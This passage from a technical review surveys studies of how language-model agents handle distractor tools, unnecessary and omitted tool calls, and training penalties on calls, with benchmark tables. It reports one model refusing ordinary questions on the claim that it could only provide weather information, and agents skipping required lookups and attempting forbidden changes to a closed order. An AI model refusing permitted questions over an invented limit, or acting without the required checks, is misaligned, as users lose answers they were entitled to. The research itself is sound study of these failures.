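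Each longer list contained all the shorter ones, which makes the comparison between 5 and 50 distractors fairer. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, at the lowest and highest levels of similarity.

| Distractors | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 82% | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| 5 from another branch | 92% | 85% | 81% | 74% | 72% |
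| 50 from another branch | 90% | 86% | 85% | 68% | 57% |
| 5 with shared keywords | 91% | 81% | 78% | 65% | 62% |
| 50 with shared keywords | 88% | 82% | 85% | 68% | 59% |

Task length has by far the largest effect on accuracy, which falls by 20 to 33 points between two steps and six in every row, including the one with no distractors. The number of distractors has the smallest effect. Going from 5 to 50 usually changes accuracy by a few points, and often raises it. The one large drop, from 72% to 57% at six steps, is probably noise, because 72% is well above the 60% that the model scored with no distractors.

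Similarity has a small, inconsistent effect. With five distractors, the most similar ones lower scores by 3 to 9 points on problems of three to five steps, but with 50 distractors the difference mostly disappears. Choi and colleagues conclude that similarity amplifies the effect of length and that the similarity levels differ most clearly at seven steps or more. The evidence for this is thin because those groups are probably small, with about 15 problems at seven steps and 7 at eight or more, judging by published rates that are mostly multiples of 1/15 in the first group and multiples of 1/7 in the second.

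Results on a second measure are also mixed. This measure is the share of problems a model still solved after the researchers added distractors, out of those it had solved with only the needed tools. As the distractors went from least to most similar, the share fell from 94.3% to 86.9% for Qwen2.5 7B, stayed at about 90% for GPT-4o-mini, and rose from 66.1% to 73.0% for Llama 3 8B.

Distractors barely affected the accuracy of the newer models in the experiment. With five distractors added, GPT-5 stayed at 99.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 99.2% to 99.0%, and Claude 4.6 went from 98.4% to 97.8%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models choose between tools, though, because the models could solve nearly all the problems without any. GPT-5 called a tool on only 3.9% of problems even when it had just the needed ones. Gemini did use tools more often when distractors were present, going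 from 5.4% of problems with the needed tools alone to 18.9% with five distractors added.

When the researchers removed the needed tools and left only distractors, adding more distractors improved accuracy. On three-step problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 67% with 5 distractors from another branch to 77% with 50, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 14% to 38%. A longer list may be more likely to contain a usable substitute. In one run, Qwen2.5 7B had no tool for complex numbers, so it treated each number as a vector and got the right answer with the vector-adding tool.

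### Tools whose inputs fit

*TOOLMATH* measures similarity by comparing names and descriptions. FuncBenchGen instead varies whether an irrelevant function can accept a value that a required function produces. Maekawa and colleagues call such a function *connected*. A tool that signed people up for the shop's newsletter would be connected, because it would accept the email address that get_order returns. The catalogue tool list_products would be *disconnected*, because it doesn't accept any value from the order.

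Most of the models did worst with connected functions. Disconnected ones had a mixed effect. GPT-5 did slightly better with them than with no irrelevant functions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. The paper plots these results without printing the rates, but some can be calculated from its other averages. If those averages cover the same runs, GPT-5 succeeded about 57% of the time with connected functions and five required calls, compared with 80% when no functions were added and about 79% when only half or none of the added functions were connected.

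GPT-5 needed to reason at length to handle the distractors. At minimum reasoning effort, it still solved more than half of the five-call tasks without distractors, but fewer than 20% in every setting that included them.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, offer an explanation for why models so often call an irrelevant tool when the request fits its inputs. They built 5,050 test items in which the only available tool can't do what the user wants but has an input for every detail in the request. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The tool takes a game title and a region, so both details fit, but it checks sales of Nintendo Switch games.

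Researchers tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When requests were paired with random tools, each model tried to call the tool in at most 0.16% of cases. When details in the request fitted the parameters of an unneeded tool, the rates ranged from 10.5% to 41.9%. Adding four more parameters to each tool, with matching details in the request, raised the highest rate to 90.4%. The researchers call this tendency to use a tool because its parameters fit the request *structural alignment bias*.

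Two follow-up tests suggest that the fit between a request and a tool's parameters causes the wrong calls. In one, the researchers replaced one parameter with one that the request didn't mention, such as whether to include downloadable content, and Qwen3 8B's rate of wrong calls fell from 53.4% to 23.2%. In the other, they moved details from the parameters into the tool's description. For example, a tool that recommended sandals by gender and foot condition became one that recommended men's sandals by foot condition. This made the tool's text more similar to the request, yet Qwen3 8B's rate fell from 83.1% to 57.1% when they moved four details. That may be why similar descriptions did so little harm in *TOOLMATH*.

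The researchers also examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. They found one group of connections that checks whether the tool serves the user's goal and another that matches details to parameters. Strengthening the first group and weakening the second cut Qwen3 8B's wrong calls from 51.6% to 6.5% on tools that the researchers hadn't used to find the connections. Its score on a general test of single tool calls fell only from 71 to 67, and its score on parallel calls rose from 62 to 66. This is good evidence that the two groups influence the decision, but it doesn't show whether the bias comes from general training or from training on tool use.

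The researchers checked only whether a model's first output was the marker that opens a tool call, and they mostly tested models with reasoning turned off. Turning it on lowered the rate from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3 8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for the 14B version. A more important limit for a distractor-tool test is that the right tool was never available. A model that calls the Nintendo tool when it has nothing else might well choose the PlayStation tool if it had both. The results for connected functions suggest that inputs that fit a tool still cause trouble when the right tools are present, but none of these studies tested that with realistic tools.

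### Tools for questions that the model can answer

Structural alignment bias explains why a model calls the wrong tool, but not why it uses a working, suitable tool it doesn't need, such as a calculator for sums it can do without one. Zeng and colleagues propose two causes for this. One is that training rewards only correct final answers and so doesn't penalize extra calls. The other is a *knowledge epistemic illusion*, their term for models' tendency to underestimate what they know.

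To test the second idea, they had each model answer school and competition mathematics questions 1,024 times without tools, and used the share of correct answers to estimate how well it could solve each question alone. Then they gave it a tool that runs Python code. The researchers found no pattern of models using the tool less as their unaided accuracy rose, though a sensible model would. Qwen3 8B averaged 2.2 calls per question even where it was right more than 90% of the time alone. On questions where it was right less than 20% of the time, it often made no call at all.

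The frontier models were no better at aiming their calls. They averaged 0.53 calls on easy questions and 0.58 on hard ones. The tool was still very useful on the hard questions, where it raised their average accuracy from 16.4% to 46.0%, so an agent that simply stopped calling tools would lose a lot. (Sorting the questions by each model's score without tools probably inflates this gain, just as it inflates the loss on easy questions.)

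These results show that the models called tools at the wrong times. They are weaker evidence that the models misjudged their own knowledge, because a model that had simply learned to call Python whenever a prompt contained a number would behave in much the same way.

### Answers that disappear

An unneeded tool can also change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't call it. Paturi and colleagues designed their September 2026 experiment to isolate this effect. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects and gave each subject one tool. In each pair, one question needs the tool and the other doesn't. The astronomy tool, for example, looks up current data such as today's distance from Earth to Mars, but the model should be able to name the planet closest to the Sun without it.

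Six models answered the second kind of question with and without the tool. Nothing else changed, and the models weren't told to use or avoid it. With the tool added, correct answers fell overall from 98.2% to 63.5%. The last column of the table shows the effect of an added instruction.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Called the tool | Correct, tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
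| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Unnecessary tool calls could explain a larger share of errors for some models than for others. Flash-Lite failed without calling the tool in at least 68.8% of trials, even if every call it made led to a wrong answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 8.4%, so unnecessary calls could account for most of its errors. Llama called the tool so often that these calls could account for all of its errors. Grok called the tool in about one trial in six but still answered every question correctly.

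The models did especially badly in geography and indefinite integration. The integration tool evaluates *definite* integrals, which is very close to the task in the question. The researchers suggest that some models treat a tool's job as the limit of what they may talk about. Flash-Lite's response that it could only provide weather information fits this explanation. The experiment doesn't show how often this happened, because the judge recorded only whether each answer was correct and didn't separate refusals from wrong answers.

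The same thing could happen to the refund agent after it has sent the receipt. If the customer then asks how many euro cents make a euro, the agent should just answer. Paturi and colleagues tested this situation too by putting a successful tool call earlier in the conversation. The models had lost 1,056 answers when the tool became available. With the earlier call added, they recovered 410 of those but lost 232 that they had previously kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total changed by only 2.4 points because its 74 recovered answers nearly offset its 86 new losses. The researchers ran each question only once per condition, so some of these changes are probably random.

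Other studies find similar losses. In Zeng and colleagues' arithmetic test, GPT-5.2's accuracy on easy questions fell from 99.3% to 95.0% when it had the Python tool, although it called the tool only once per ten questions on average. One possible reason is that the function-calling format can itself lower accuracy, an effect that *Are Tools All We Need?* separates from the benefit of the tool's computation.

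Even a useful tool can make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) gave models a program that simulates water chemistry. The better models scored higher overall with it, but on questions where the program's output was short, GPT-5.2 missed half of the questions it had answered correctly without the program, while a Claude Sonnet model missed 9.1%. Since the questions were multiple-choice, some of the correct answers that were lost may have been lucky guesses.

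### The cost of getting the answers back

Paturi and colleagues recovered most of the lost answers by instructing the models that tools are optional and don't limit what they may answer, and that they should call a tool only when the question needs it and otherwise answer from their own knowledge. They describe this instruction as one sentence, but the printed version has four. With it, the average across the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0%.

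The risk is that the model will also stop calling the tool when it needs to. The next table shows the results for the 500 questions that needed the tool.

| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Called the tool, before | Called the tool, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78.8% | 95.8% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.6% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.4% | 86.8% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
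| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.6% | 79.8% | 94.4% | 72.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 86.0% | 85.4% | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.0% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The paper stresses the losses, which are clearest for GPT-OSS. That model had almost no problem to begin with, and it gained 0.6 points on questions that didn't need the tool but lost 4.8 points on those that did. Flash-Lite and Llama, however, improved a great deal on both kinds of question, and the average on questions that needed the tool rose from 79.7% to 88.2%. Whether the instruction is worth adding therefore depends on the model, and a developer would need to test it on both kinds of question first. Because the experiment gave each model only one tool at a time, it doesn't show how the instruction would affect a task like the refund, which needs three calls in a row.

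### Why the studies disagree

The studies agree that models differ greatly in how they react to the same unneeded tools, and that longer tasks are much harder with or without distractors. Their results seem to conflict on whether a larger toolset lowers accuracy. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120. In *TOOLMATH*, the same model scored 59.6% with only the needed tools and 60.6% with five distractors, and going from 5 distractors to 50 made little difference. The most likely reason is that the model could solve many of the mathematics problems without the right tools, since it still scored 56.3% with five distractors and none of the needed tools.

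*GatewayBench* (2026) found no drop in GPT-5.1's success rate on one system that shows the model every tool. The rate was 52.3% with 158 unneeded tools, 52.0% with 254 and 54.0% with 358. The comparison starts at 158, so the first score would already include any harm from the first hundred or so. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, a Qwen agent finished nine of ten tasks with 42 tools and again with 200, but its average time per task rose from 9.8 seconds to 22.1. With 2,000 tools it finished none, because the tool definitions no longer fit in its context, not because it chose the wrong tools.

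Removing unneeded tools doesn't always help. For example, the software-repair agents that Iskandar and Gamez tested fixed about as many bugs with the two least helpful tools as without them.

The studies also differ on how often models call a tool too early. In *ToolMenuBench* this happened 0.04 times per task with the full menu. In FuncBenchGen, 79.6% of GPT-5's faulty calls used a value that it hadn't obtained yet. The benchmarks' designs probably explain much of the difference. *ToolMenuBench* gives the model an up-to-date list of what it has at every step, while in FuncBenchGen the model has to keep track itself. When Maekawa and colleagues repeated all the known values after each call, GPT-5's success with five required functions and up to 40 connected ones rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, about the same as its score with no irrelevant functions and no reminders. Some of the harm that looks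 like distraction may therefore come from models losing track of the values they have, which a harness can fix without hiding any tools.

Rates of calling irrelevant tools vary even more. The leading models that Zeng and colleagues tested made a wrong call on about a fifth of BFCL's irrelevance items. Liu, Lin and colleagues got rates from almost zero to 90.4% with one group of models just by changing how well the tool's parameters fitted the request, so an irrelevance score means little unless the tester also reports how closely the tools fit the request.

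Whether agents make too many or too few tool calls depends partly on the mix of tasks. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) counts both unnecessary and missing calls. In its tasks that rely on external functions, nearly all the errors were missing calls, and DeepSeek-R1 had an omission rate of 44%. When a task mixed steps that needed tools with steps that didn't, models made both errors about equally often. A test with only tasks that rely on external functions would therefore suggest that agents should call more tools, while a test with only irrelevance items would suggest that they should call fewer.

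A model with a large toolset can score low for reasons other than the extra tools. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models more than 300 tools in simulated apps for shopping, messaging, flights and other services. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.3% of the tasks, while people with the same tools and documentation completed 93.6%. But the hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools and over 60 calls, which would be difficult even without distractors. To measure the harm from the extra tools, a tester has to run the same tasks again with only the needed ones. A third run with no tools shows which answers the model could have given by itself.

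## The trade-off between doing every required step and avoiding extra ones

A developer who wants an agent to make fewer unnecessary calls can ask for this in the prompt or penalize calls during training. Either way, the agent may also stop making calls that it needs, as GPT-OSS 20B did when Paturi and colleagues told it that tools were optional. The case for penalizing extra calls rests on three premises:

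1. Unnecessary calls have real costs.
2. The model can tell which calls are unnecessary.
3. Pressure against calling removes mostly unnecessary calls.

There is good evidence that extra calls are costly. Models also contain information about when they need a tool, but they often fail to act on it. Pressure to make fewer calls may or may not remove the right ones, depending on how the developer applies it. Simply asking a model to use tools sparingly often removes many calls that the task needed.

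### What the extra calls cost

*CARE-PO* measured unnecessary tool calls on GAIA, a set of questions that can take many searches, files and calculations to answer. Qwen3.5 9B had four tools and could make up to 20 calls per question. A second language model, which knew the correct answers, judged that 61.0% of Qwen's calls could have been deleted or merged with a neighboring call.

After training that penalized tool calls, the 9B model averaged 3.42 calls per question instead of 8.26, with almost the same success rate. It wrote 45% less text and processed 67% less. Processing fell more than the number of calls, which dropped 59%, because every result stays in the context.

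Some kinds of waste were also associated with wrong answers. The table covers 183 runs with at least one removable call, all from the 9B and 27B models.

| Kind of waste | Share of runs with it | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that add nothing new | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Near-identical repeats | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Side searches after ignoring a useful clue | 41.5% | 73.7% |

This doesn't prove that the waste caused the errors, since a hard question could produce both. In the last row, the underlying fault is a missing call. In one 20-call run, six sets of search results contained a link to the World Bank table that the agent needed, but the agent never opened it. Only five of its calls advanced the task.

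The 61.0% measures waste in hindsight, and it includes searches that confirmed a fact the agent had already found. The judge agreed almost perfectly with a mechanical test for near-duplicates, but that test flagged only about a sixth of the calls the judge labeled, so the judge's other labels are less certain.

### Information about need inside the model

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested whether models can tell when they need a tool. The researchers built 15 kinds of single-step task and three kinds of chained task, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to name the capital of France, while a hard one might be to answer a question about an invented place that appears only in the tool's documents. Six models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, first attempted every task without tools. If a model failed a task, the researchers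 recorded that it needed a tool.

They then looked at each model's *hidden state*, the numbers that represent the text inside the network, after the model had read the task but before it wrote anything. They trained a simple classifier, a *linear probe*, to predict from these numbers whether the model would need a tool. Given one single-step task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe gave the higher score to the one that needed a tool 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It also did well within each level of difficulty, so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

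The paper's title slightly overstates this evidence, because a classifier trained on the right answers can find information that the model itself never uses. Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting usually gave worse results than using the probe. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call.

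Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), whose paper is also called *To Call or Not to Call*, suggest that models call tools they don't need because of a built-in lean towards calling. They separated the internal signals for calling from those against it in six models, and found that the models were evenly balanced between the two choices only when the signals against calling were stronger. Cancelling the lean reduced unneeded calls and had a negligible effect on needed ones.

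This evidence is about whether a model needs any tool at all. The refund agent does need tools and has to choose the right ones from seven, a choice the probe wasn't tested on.

### Asking for fewer calls

The same researchers tried five prompts. One required tool use, one gave no instruction, and the other three told the model to use tools only if necessary, to use them sparingly because they were expensive, or not to use them at all. They compared each of the last three with the no-instruction prompt, dividing the accuracy lost by the average number of calls saved per task.

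Asking Qwen3 4B to use tools sparingly lowered its accuracy by 17.3 points per call saved on easy tasks and 42.4 points on hard ones. If the prompt had removed only unnecessary calls, both figures would have been close to zero. Some calls were necessary even on easy tasks, since the model could answer only about three quarters of them without tools.

The table gives averages for all six models on the single-step tasks. Its last row shows a method that uses the probe.

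| Method | Calls saved per task | Change in accuracy | Points lost per saved call, easy tasks | Points lost per saved call, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | 0.06 | −1.0 | 3.5 | 44.4 |
| Use sparingly | 0.46 | −8.4 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| Do not use any tools | 0.71 | −28.7 | 25.2 | 60.4 |
| Probe | 0.48 | −1.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Asking models to use tools sparingly removed more calls from easy tasks (0.55 per task) than from hard ones (0.35 per task), but the models needed many of the calls removed from hard tasks. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. It made nearly two calls per task without instructions, and when told to use tools sparingly, it made 22% fewer calls and its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.2%.

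The probe method, Probe&Prefill, avoids about as many tool calls as that prompt but loses only a fifth as much accuracy. After the model reads a task, the probe estimates the chance that the task needs a tool. If the estimate is below a chosen threshold, the software starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then writes the rest of the reply, which may not follow the opening sentence.

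A developer can adjust the threshold to save more or fewer calls. These are the results for Qwen3 4B on 2,250 single-step tasks:

| Threshold | Total calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 2,118 | 89.2% |
| 0.1 | 2,216 | 91.1% |
| 0.3 | 1,707 | 90.4% |
| 0.5 | 1,309 | 88.5% |
| 0.7 | 1,026 | 84.8% |
| 0.9 | 657 | 74.7% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the model made fewer calls and got more answers right than it did without the probe. Higher thresholds saved more calls but reduced accuracy, and the accuracy lost per call saved kept growing. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 caused about one more wrong answer for every nine calls saved, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 caused one more for every 1.6 calls saved.

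The method doesn't suit every model. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points at a threshold of 0.5, and it often ignored the suggested opening.

### Charging for calls in training

*CARE-PO* puts the pressure into training and gives each training task its own budget. A language model takes a successful run of the task, reduces it to the essential steps, and lists the evidence that those steps have to find. The number of steps becomes the budget. The cost of a new attempt is:

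cost = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of the required evidence not found

A repeated call therefore counts twice, and an agent that skips half the evidence pays as if it had used half the budget. The reward is:

reward = value × (1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − cost)))

A correct answer gets a value of 1, while a wrong answer gets at most 0.30, depending on how much evidence the agent found. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the multiplier stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The number γ controls how strongly the reward responds to each call.

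Suppose the budget is four calls and γ is 1. A correct answer with all the evidence scores 1.23 if the agent made two calls, 1.00 if it made four and 0.62 if it made eight. A wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one, and a wrong answer with no calls scores 0.

During training, most prompts carry a tag for low or high effort. Near the budget, the penalty for a call is 2.25 times as large under the low tag as under the high one. Users can then choose either setting without retraining the model. The table shows the results on 165 GAIA questions.

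| Model | Setting | Correct answers | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | Before training | 27.5% | 8.27 |
| | Low effort | 31.9% | 5.01 |
| | High effort | 31.9% | 7.60 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Before training | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| | Low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| | High effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Before training | 51.3% | 10.66 |
| | Low effort | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| | High effort | 54.7% | 6.12 |

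The two settings are meant to let users choose between fewer calls and higher accuracy, but only the 9B model showed this trade-off. The 4B model was equally accurate at both settings, and the 27B model did better with fewer calls.

Training helped much more than prompting did. When the researchers stated a call budget in the prompt, the untrained 9B model's success rate fell to 35.4% and it made slightly more calls than before.

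Runs that used all 20 calls account for 58.5% of the total reduction in calls, and before training, almost all of these runs ended in a wrong answer. The share of the 9B model's runs that reached this limit fell from 15.6% before training to 1.4% with the low setting.

The judge rated 21% of the removed calls as necessary and estimated that 61.0% of the original calls were removable. By these figures, training removed about three quarters of the unnecessary calls and about a third of the necessary ones. Accuracy probably held up because the trained model found shorter routes to some answers and avoided some of the runaway failures.

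The method did worse on four other sets of questions, most of which need only two facts and so leave little waste to remove. On one of them, 2Wiki, the 9B model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with low effort and to 70.4% with high effort. The 9B model also lost accuracy on the other three sets. The 4B and 27B models had no significant losses.

Penalizing tool calls can make a model stop using tools almost entirely, as happened with a competing method, OTC-PO. It compares each attempt with the shortest correct attempt in the same group, so the target drops as the model makes fewer calls. After 300 training steps, the 27B model was making only 0.01 calls per attempt. In a longer run, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training fell. To prevent this, *CARE-PO* fixes the budgets in advance and adds a known successful run to each group for comparison.

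### Rewarding evidence

In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded individual tool calls for finding what the task needs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with tools for image cropping, image search and text search. For each training question, a stronger model wrote an *evidence path* listing the facts the agent must find and a suitable tool for each.

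The agent earns credit when it makes a call to find one of these facts, and more if it states the fact correctly in its next reasoning step. It loses credit for calls that target nothing on the path and for returning to a target it has already tried. In a sample of 300 runs per model, the penalty for returning to a target reduced repeated calls from 13.5% of all calls to 1.0%.

Choosing the wrong tool was still the most common fault. This limits the method's usefulness for a distractor-tool test, because an agent can avoid all repetition and still call list_products when it needs get_order.

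With the full reward, the model averaged 1.55 calls per question and 69.69% accuracy. A version rewarded only for correct answers averaged 3.11 calls and 69.63% accuracy, although differences in its training data make the comparison less reliable. Another version received no credit for finding the facts and no penalty for repeats. It averaged 5.36 calls, and its accuracy on search questions was 34.58%, compared with 59.44% with the full reward. This suggests that rewarding an agent for looking in the right place isn't enough unless the reward also depends on finding the facts there.

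### Fewer invented tools, but less useful agents

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found a clearer conflict between restraint and usefulness. They gave models requests that required a particular tool but didn't provide that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The paper calls the second test a distractor task, but because the needed tool is missing, it measures irrelevance detection rather than the ability to choose from a mix of relevant and irrelevant tools.

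The researchers compared several versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Reinforcement learning made the model better at tasks that required tools, but also much more likely to invent or misuse them. The researchers then tried two remedies on the version that had learned to reason before acting. The task reward in the last column comes from a separate set of tool-use problems.

| Version | Error rate, no tools | Error rate, one irrelevant tool | Task reward |
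|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Preference training shows a model pairs of replies and teaches it to favor the better one. Here, the better reply acknowledged that the needed tool was missing or, if the tool was available, used it. The researchers added the pairs with an available tool to stop the model from becoming passive, but its task reward still fell by about a quarter.

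The versions with higher task rewards also made more errors, without exception. But two remedies tested on one 7B model are too little evidence for Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing these errors unavoidably makes a model less useful. The warning was also a poor test of prompting, at least with the irrelevant tool, because it only prohibited tools the model hadn't been given, and the calculator was available to it.

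### Calls that agents leave out

Pressure to make fewer calls is especially risky if agents already skip steps. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) turned six manuals, including a retailer's service policy and an airline safety guide, into 285 tasks with automatic checks. A check can require a call, forbid one or specify the order of two calls. Six models attempted every task five times.

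Of the 10,895 failed checks, 58% involved a required call that the agent never made correctly. Another 18% involved a missing *anchor*, the call that an ordering rule refers to. If a rule requires the agent to assign a warehouse picker after checking the inventory, the inventory check is the anchor. Together, these omissions account for 76% of the failures, compared with 20% for forbidden calls and 2% for calls in the wrong order.

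These figures don't show that agents omit calls more often than they make unnecessary ones. An extra call fails a check only if it is forbidden, so a harmless extra lookup usually isn't counted as an error. A required call with the wrong arguments counts as missing, and skipping one lookup can cause several checks to fail.

The tools that agents most often failed to call were nearly all for looking things up. In the retail tasks, for example, get_item_details accounted for 615 failures. One customer wanted to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6 36B made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, and correctly left it alone in all five attempts. Qwen3 8.2B and Gemma 4 8.0B read the order and immediately tried to change it, and failed all five. Each made only two calls, one of which was forbidden, so a test that only counted calls would have ranked them above Qwen3.6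 36B.

*ToolFailBench*, which scores unnecessary and omitted calls separately, also found many omissions. Of the 19 models in its main comparison, 17 called a tool on at most 1.61% of the questions that didn't need one, but skipped the tool on 11.80% to 28.53% of the questions that did. The table shows five of the 19.

| Model | Skipped a needed tool | Called an unneeded tool |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.80% | 0.81% |
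| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.64% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.53% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.23% | 77.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.64% | 98.39% |

The 17 restrained models show a hint of a trade-off. On average, the 12 that never called an unneeded tool skipped a needed one 20.9% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the five that occasionally made unneeded calls. The evidence is weak because those five made unneeded calls on at most about four questions each, and the models differ in many other ways.

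A model can call tools constantly and still miss required calls, as both Llama models did. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on almost every question that didn't need one, but failed to make a valid call on a fifth of the questions that did.

Unneeded calls are very rare on *ToolFailBench*, while 61.0% of calls on GAIA were removable. The difference in setup helps explain this gap. *ToolFailBench* allows only one round of tool calls per question, and its prompts specify when the model should call a tool and when it should answer directly. A GAIA agent can make 20 calls in a row, so it has far more chances to repeat itself or make calls unrelated to the task.

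### Careful checks and variable budgets

One objection to penalizing calls is that checking is prudent, and the skipped lookups support it. Checking an order again before a $200 refund can be worthwhile even if the order has rarely changed.

In one GAIA example, the 27B model made 15 calls before training. After training, it made three calls with the low setting and seven with the high setting. It answered correctly each time. The four extra calls with the high setting all rechecked information the model had already found.

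A penalty on tool calls can cause omissions even if the agent perfectly judges how likely each call is to be needed. Suppose training penalizes each call a tenth as much as failing the task. The agent should then skip any call that has less than a 10% chance of being needed. Over a hundred tasks, each with one call that has a 5% chance of being needed, it skips a hundred calls and fails about five tasks. Developers accept some version of this trade-off whenever they choose a penalty, whether they write it as λ or as a budget.

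The best reply to the objection is that the penalty can vary by situation. A shop could let its agent check an order before a payment without penalty, but penalize it for browsing the catalogue. *CARE-PO* shows that a model can learn to respond to different penalties. One more call adds a third to the penalty when a task's budget is three calls, but only a tenth when the budget is ten.

However, those budgets depend on how many steps a task needs, and the effort tags depend on how much the user wants to spend. Neither reflects the damage a mistake could do. The experiments also used only question answering, where a wrong answer didn't move money or delete anything. Budgets based on risk are sensible, but these experiments didn't test them.

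An agent may also discover the risk only by checking. The item swap looked routine until the lookups showed that the order was closed. For clearly dangerous actions, a fixed rule is safer than a penalty. The harness could refuse to change an order until the agent has read it, as EffectWorld does with its records.

### When both errors fall together

One way to understand these results is to imagine that an agent estimates how likely each call is to be needed and makes the call if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Asking the agent to use tools sparingly mostly raises the threshold, so it makes fewer unnecessary calls but omits more necessary ones. Better estimates can reduce both errors.

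On the chained tasks, which need three steps in a row, Qwen3 32B made 55% fewer calls with the probe and lost no accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had been making too few calls. With the probe it made 35% more, and its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2%. Llama 3.3 70B made 82% more calls, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%. A penalty on calls would have pushed both Llama models to make fewer calls when they needed to make more.

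A better toolset can also reduce unnecessary calls and improve accuracy. Long and colleagues trained a model with only search tools and tested it on questions about fine details in images. When they added a zoom tool it had not used in training, its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.3% and its average number of calls fell from 1.68 to 1.29. The model had apparently been using searches to make up for the missing zoom tool.

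Developers are more likely to have to trade unneeded calls for skipped ones when a task prompts few unneeded calls, or when the model already makes few. The two-fact questions that hurt the 9B model's performance are an example of the first case. A model that skips a quarter of its needed calls and makes no unneeded ones is an example of the second, since more pressure to avoid calls could only make it worse.

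The same instruction can lower a model's accuracy on some tasks and raise it on others. On the single-step tasks, telling Qwen3 4B to use tools sparingly cut its calls by 77% and its accuracy by 18.5 points. On the chained tasks, it cut calls from 1,719 to 83, and accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.6%. The model could solve about three quarters of the chained tasks even when told not to use tools, so most of its calls there had been unnecessary. A developer who tested the prompt only on the chained tasks would have concluded that it didn't reduce accuracy.

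## How small models perform

Small models, meaning open-weight models of up to about 10 billion parameters, can run on an ordinary computer, so developers would like to use them for routine tool calls. They often fail at tasks that use tools, but a low completion rate doesn't show why. A model might use up its turns on needless calls, stop before it has finished, choose the wrong tool, or write a call that the harness can't read. Small models fail in all of these ways, and models of similar size can fail in opposite ways.

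### Tools with declared effects

Kovalenko and Redchych tested four small models in EffectWorld, their simulated office. EffectWorld has 18 tools for a calendar, mailbox, contacts and task list. Each tool has one of four effect labels. By default the model doesn't see the labels, but its instructions state the rules in words.

| Effect | What a call does | Office example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
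| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the value is already known |
| Read | Looks something up | Find events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Move an event | Read the record first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

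Each tool also has a list of the records it reads and changes, and a flag for whether calling it twice has the same effect as calling it once. For example, moving an event to 4 PM twice is harmless, but sending an email twice delivers a second copy.

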